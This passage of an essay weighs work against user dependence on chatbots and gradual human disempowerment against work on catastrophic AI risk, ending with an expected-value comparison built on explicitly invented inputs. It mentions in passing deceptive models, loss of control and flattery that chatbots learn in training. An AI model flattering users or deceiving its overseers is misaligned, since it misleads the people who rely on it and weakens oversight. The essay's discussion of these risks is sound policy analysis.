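4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.
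5. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, possibly to the point of extinction.

In the part about culture, Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companions can easily supply limitless affection and patience, which most people cannot get from other people. They expect companions to take over some of the roles of friends, partners, advisers and therapists, and they worry that society will not learn to handle the risks quickly enough. They say this outcome isn't obviously bad in itself but would leave people less able to steer their culture. If Owen stops arguing with his friends at the pub, for instance, they have less influence on one another's opinions.

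*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a more specific link. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. Suppose an editor lets a chatbot decide which stories matter and approves whatever it suggests. If this makes her newspaper faster and cheaper to produce, competitors who still make their own judgements may go out of business. Important work could then drift away from human values while people remained nominally in charge.

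If gradual disempowerment is the reason for making dependence a priority, practical dependence matters more than emotional dependence. The editor who has stopped using her own judgement affects society more than Owen's evening conversations about Roman roads do. People who hold this view should therefore probably spend less time on companion apps and more on how people rely on chatbots at work.

The argument also gives alignment researchers less reason to take the lead than it might seem. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because the pressure comes from competition between companies and between states. An employer could replace its staff with AI that nobody depended on. Kulveit and colleagues recommend governance as well as technical research, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. A broader definition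 of alignment would cover more of the problem, but a chatbot that looked after its user's interests perfectly could still be part of an economy that no longer needed the user.

Whether any of this will happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technology will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If governments or the public forced a long interruption, people would have more time to notice what they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that noticing may not be enough, because anyone who resists the pressure to adopt AI risks losing to those who don't.

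### Severity, and who else would act

People who oppose making dependence prevention a core priority give the most weight to the fact that dependence is usually less severe and easier to correct than the disasters alignment researchers fear.

In their review, Bengio and colleagues place risks to human autonomy under systemic risks and loss of control under malfunctions. They also distinguish risks that are already causing documented harm from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. They don't rank the risks by this classification, and severity alone isn't enough to rank them, because some people are certainly suffering now, though the number is unknown, while the greater harm may never occur. Some injuries attributed to chatbots are also irreversible, such as the children's deaths over which families are suing.

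The other main objection is that courts, regulators and product teams can deal with dependence, while few institutions besides AI laboratories can work on deceptive models. But courts and regulators still need technical research to measure dependence and to remove flattery that comes from training. The objection therefore depends on how much of this research would get done without alignment researchers, which may be very little.

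Addressing dependence doesn't require a large programme. If a laboratory has fifty people working on deception and nobody on long-term effects, the first person it assigns to dependence could achieve more than a fifty-first working on deception. The case for assigning a hundredth person to dependence would be much weaker.

### A calculation with invented inputs

Suppose a laboratory can afford one more team, which could work on either user dependence or catastrophic risk at the same cost. The laboratory could try to choose between them by estimating how much good work on each would do.

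If dependence causes 1.2 million people to each lose the equivalent of 0.1 years of healthy life, or about five weeks, the total loss is 120,000 life-years. A team that reduces that loss by 10% would save 12,000 life-years.

For catastrophic risk, if there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, and the world's 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left, the expected loss is 0.1 × 8 billion × 40 = 32 billion life-years. If the team reduces the risk by one part in a million, from 10% to 9.99999%, it saves an expected 32,000 life-years. If it reduces the risk by one part in ten million, it saves 3,200.

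| The team's work | Expected loss, in life-years | Reduction | Life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 120,000 | 10% | 12,000 |
| Catastrophic risk, more effective team | 32 billion | One part in a million | 32,000 |
| Catastrophic risk, less effective team | 32 billion | One part in ten million | 3,200 |

The two kinds of work are equally valuable if the team's work on catastrophic risk would reduce that risk by about one part in 2.7 million. If the reduction would be larger, the team should work on catastrophic risk; otherwise it should work on dependence. Nobody has measured the reduction, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could distinguish one part in a million from one part in ten million. Two careful people could therefore agree about everything else and still rank the two kinds of work differently.

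The other inputs are uncertain too. The 1.2 million figure matches OpenAI's estimate of weekly users who show possible signs of heightened attachment, which is not a count of dependent people. If each person lost 0.01 life-years instead of 0.1, the dependence team would save 1,200 life-years, and even the less effective team working on catastrophic risk would save more. If each person lost 0.3, the dependence team would save 36,000, more than the catastrophic risk team in both cases.

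Two of the earlier disagreements affect this calculation. If regulators would have achieved eight of the ten percentage points of reduction without any help, the dependence team deserves credit for only two, or 2,400 life-years. If regulators would have done nothing, and the team's methods also reduce catastrophic risk by one part in ten million, its total rises from 12,000 to 15,200 life-years. A modest amount of transfer would matter a great deal because the catastrophic loss is so large.

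The sum leaves out considerations that are harder to include, such as future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse. It also leaves out the friends who lost Owen and the comfort Ruth gets from her companion, some of which a clumsy remedy could take away. Life-years are a poor measure of autonomy, since someone can live to 90 in good health having handed over most of their decisions. An average also hides how differently the two projects would turn out. The dependence team would probably help some identifiable people, while the other team would almost certainly have no effect on whether humanity survives but would have a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Some people would rely on expected value even at such small probabilities, and others would rather help the people they can be fairly sure of reaching.
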